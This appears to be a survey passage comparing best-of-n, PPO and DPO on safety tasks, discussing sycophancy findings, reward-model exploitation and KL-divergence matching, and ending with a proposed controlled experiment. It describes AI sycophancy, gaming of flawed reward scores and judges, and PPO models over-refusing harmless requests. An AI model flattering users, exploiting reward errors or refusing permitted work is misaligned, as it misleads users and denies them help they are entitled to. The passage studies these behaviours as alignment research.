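On helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO tied with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, while PPO was 10 percentage points behind both. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm therefore mattered more than the choice between reinforcement learning and DPO. With 200 prompts per comparison, a win rate of 69% has a standard error of 3.3 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

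The benchmark is a limited test of the shared target for three reasons. It used online DPO, which removes much of the usual problem with off-policy data. Its best-of-n method trained a model to imitate selected answers, so it was subject to training errors, and its best run on helpfulness and harmlessness used n = 2. Each algorithm also used its own best settings, so the KL divergence was not matched across algorithms.

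The reward model was the same within each task. However, one win rate covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a model could gain on the first and lose on the second without the table showing it. Spangher and colleagues also warn that some runs earned high rewards after collapsing into repetition. One model, asked for a summary, repeated a fragment of a word.

### Sycophancy under one preference model

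Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the clearest case of a safety-related behaviour measured under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took the preference model (their term for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, and measured three forms of sycophancy. A model shows feedback sycophancy if it praises a text more when the user says they like it, answer sycophancy if its answers shift towards the user's stated beliefs, and mimicry sycophancy if it repeats a user's mistake, in this case naming the wrong author of a famous poem.

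The best-of-n experiment drew up to 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as n grew. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback sycophancy rose and so did mimicry sycophancy, even though the preference model was the same.

Too much else differed for this to be strong evidence against the prediction. The two procedures started from different models, and reinforcement learning used its own mix of prompts. Best-of-32 is at most 2.5 nats from its reference model, but the Claude 2 run was not held to that limit. Even exact versions of the two methods can move a behaviour in opposite directions, as in the three-response example. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the effects depend on the details of the optimization, and they leave the interaction to later work. In 2026, Shapira and colleagues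 still found that the evidence did not separate the effects of the learned reward from those of the algorithm.

Changing the reward while keeping the method fixed gave a much clearer result. Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to agree convincingly with common misconceptions and drew 4,096 responses to each. They then selected the best response under two different rewards, so any difference in the results comes entirely from the reward. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses selected with the Claude 2 preference model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those selected with an ideal judge that always ranks truthful responses highest.

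Sycophancy also depends on the reference model. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through the training stages of the open models SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu, the last two of which were trained with DPO, and concluded that preference training plays only a secondary role. If that holds more widely, much of a model's sycophancy comes from the reference model, which is the starting point for all three methods.

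### Safety scores at equal divergence

An experiment at Apple comes closest to matching both the reward and the KL divergence on a safety task. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average reward possible at each divergence and measured how far PPO, GRPO and best-of-n fell short of it.

Their formula follows from the tilted distribution in one step. The log-ratio log(π*/π_ref) equals r/β − log Z. Averaging it over draws from π* and subtracting its average over draws from π_ref cancels log Z and gives

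gain in average reward = β[KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)].

In the three-response example with β = 1, the two divergences are 0.252 and 0.209 nats. Their sum, 0.461, equals the rise in average reward from 0.350 to 0.811. The rule that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence still holds for normally distributed rewards, although the paper presents the formula as disproving it.

The safety task used prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to provoke harmful answers. A 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model generated the responses, and a reward model trained on human safety comparisons scored them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the limit from 10,000 responses per prompt, varied n from 1 to 10,000, and searched widely for good PPO and GRPO settings.

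At every KL divergence, best-of-n stayed on or near the limit, while PPO and GRPO were well below it. The same happened on summaries with a smaller model. The tilted distribution that PPO and GRPO are trained to reach lies exactly on the limit, so the trained policies had not reached it. At equal divergence, their answers also scored as less safe than those of best-of-n.

These results contradict the prediction of similar rewards at equal divergence, and they confirm the 2022 finding that reinforcement learning uses KL divergence inefficiently. They are weaker evidence about harm, because the methods optimized the same score that the experiment measured. A policy that exploited errors in the safety model would therefore have been scored as safe. Comparing the methods at equal reward might give a different result, as it did in 2022. The experiment left out DPO because DPO has no explicit reward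 model.

### Refusals, random seeds and prompts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) compares PPO, DPO and two related methods on safety, but it is further from a controlled test. Its PPO runs had to stay below a KL divergence of 6, because above that level the model refused many more harmless requests. Matching the divergence across methods matters because a comparison with PPO at 10 nats would have made reinforcement learning look overcautious, when a weaker tilt would have avoided much of the problem. But the limit applied to PPO, and staying below it does not ensure that PPO has the same divergence as the other methods.

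*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained models towards and away from each preference and used the resulting weight changes to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The PPO version balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the DPO version but tended to be too cautious. PPO's results also varied much more between random seeds. Across three seeds, the overall weight changes for helpfulness had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 for DPO and 0.257 for PPO, where 1 means the same direction. Different weights can produce similar behaviour, but in a comparison based on one PPO run, a difference caused by the seed could look like an effect of the method. The reward signals also differed, since PPO used a separately trained reward model and DPO used the preference comparisons directly.

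Optimization can exploit a flawed score even without training or best-of-n sampling. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes an automated prompt change that raised an AI judge's approval of a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had copied vocabulary the judge scored highly, and the system did not find defects more precisely. Wahi compares training, selection and prompt changes mathematically, without new language-model experiments. One conclusion is that we can't rank methods by risk using their distance from the starting model, because a small change may exploit an error in the reward while a large one avoids it.

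### The missing experiment

No experiment found so far compares two of the three methods with the same reward and the same KL divergence, and also measures harm independently of that reward. The 2022 experiment measured an outcome independently of the reward, but that outcome was not about safety. The Apple experiment used a safety task without an independent measure of the outcome. The sycophancy experiment did not match the methods' starting models or their KL divergence.

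An experiment that changes only the method would need one reference model and one explicit reward. To give DPO the same target, the experimenter would sample its preference labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities implied by the reward, instead of always preferring the higher-scoring response. Each method would run with several seeds and at several strengths, set by n for best-of-n and by the KL penalty for the other two, so that the experimenter could compare the policies at equal divergence and again at equal reward. The comparison could cover only the small divergences that best-of-n can reach.

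A separate judge would then count harmful answers to new prompts. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 answers per method, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000.
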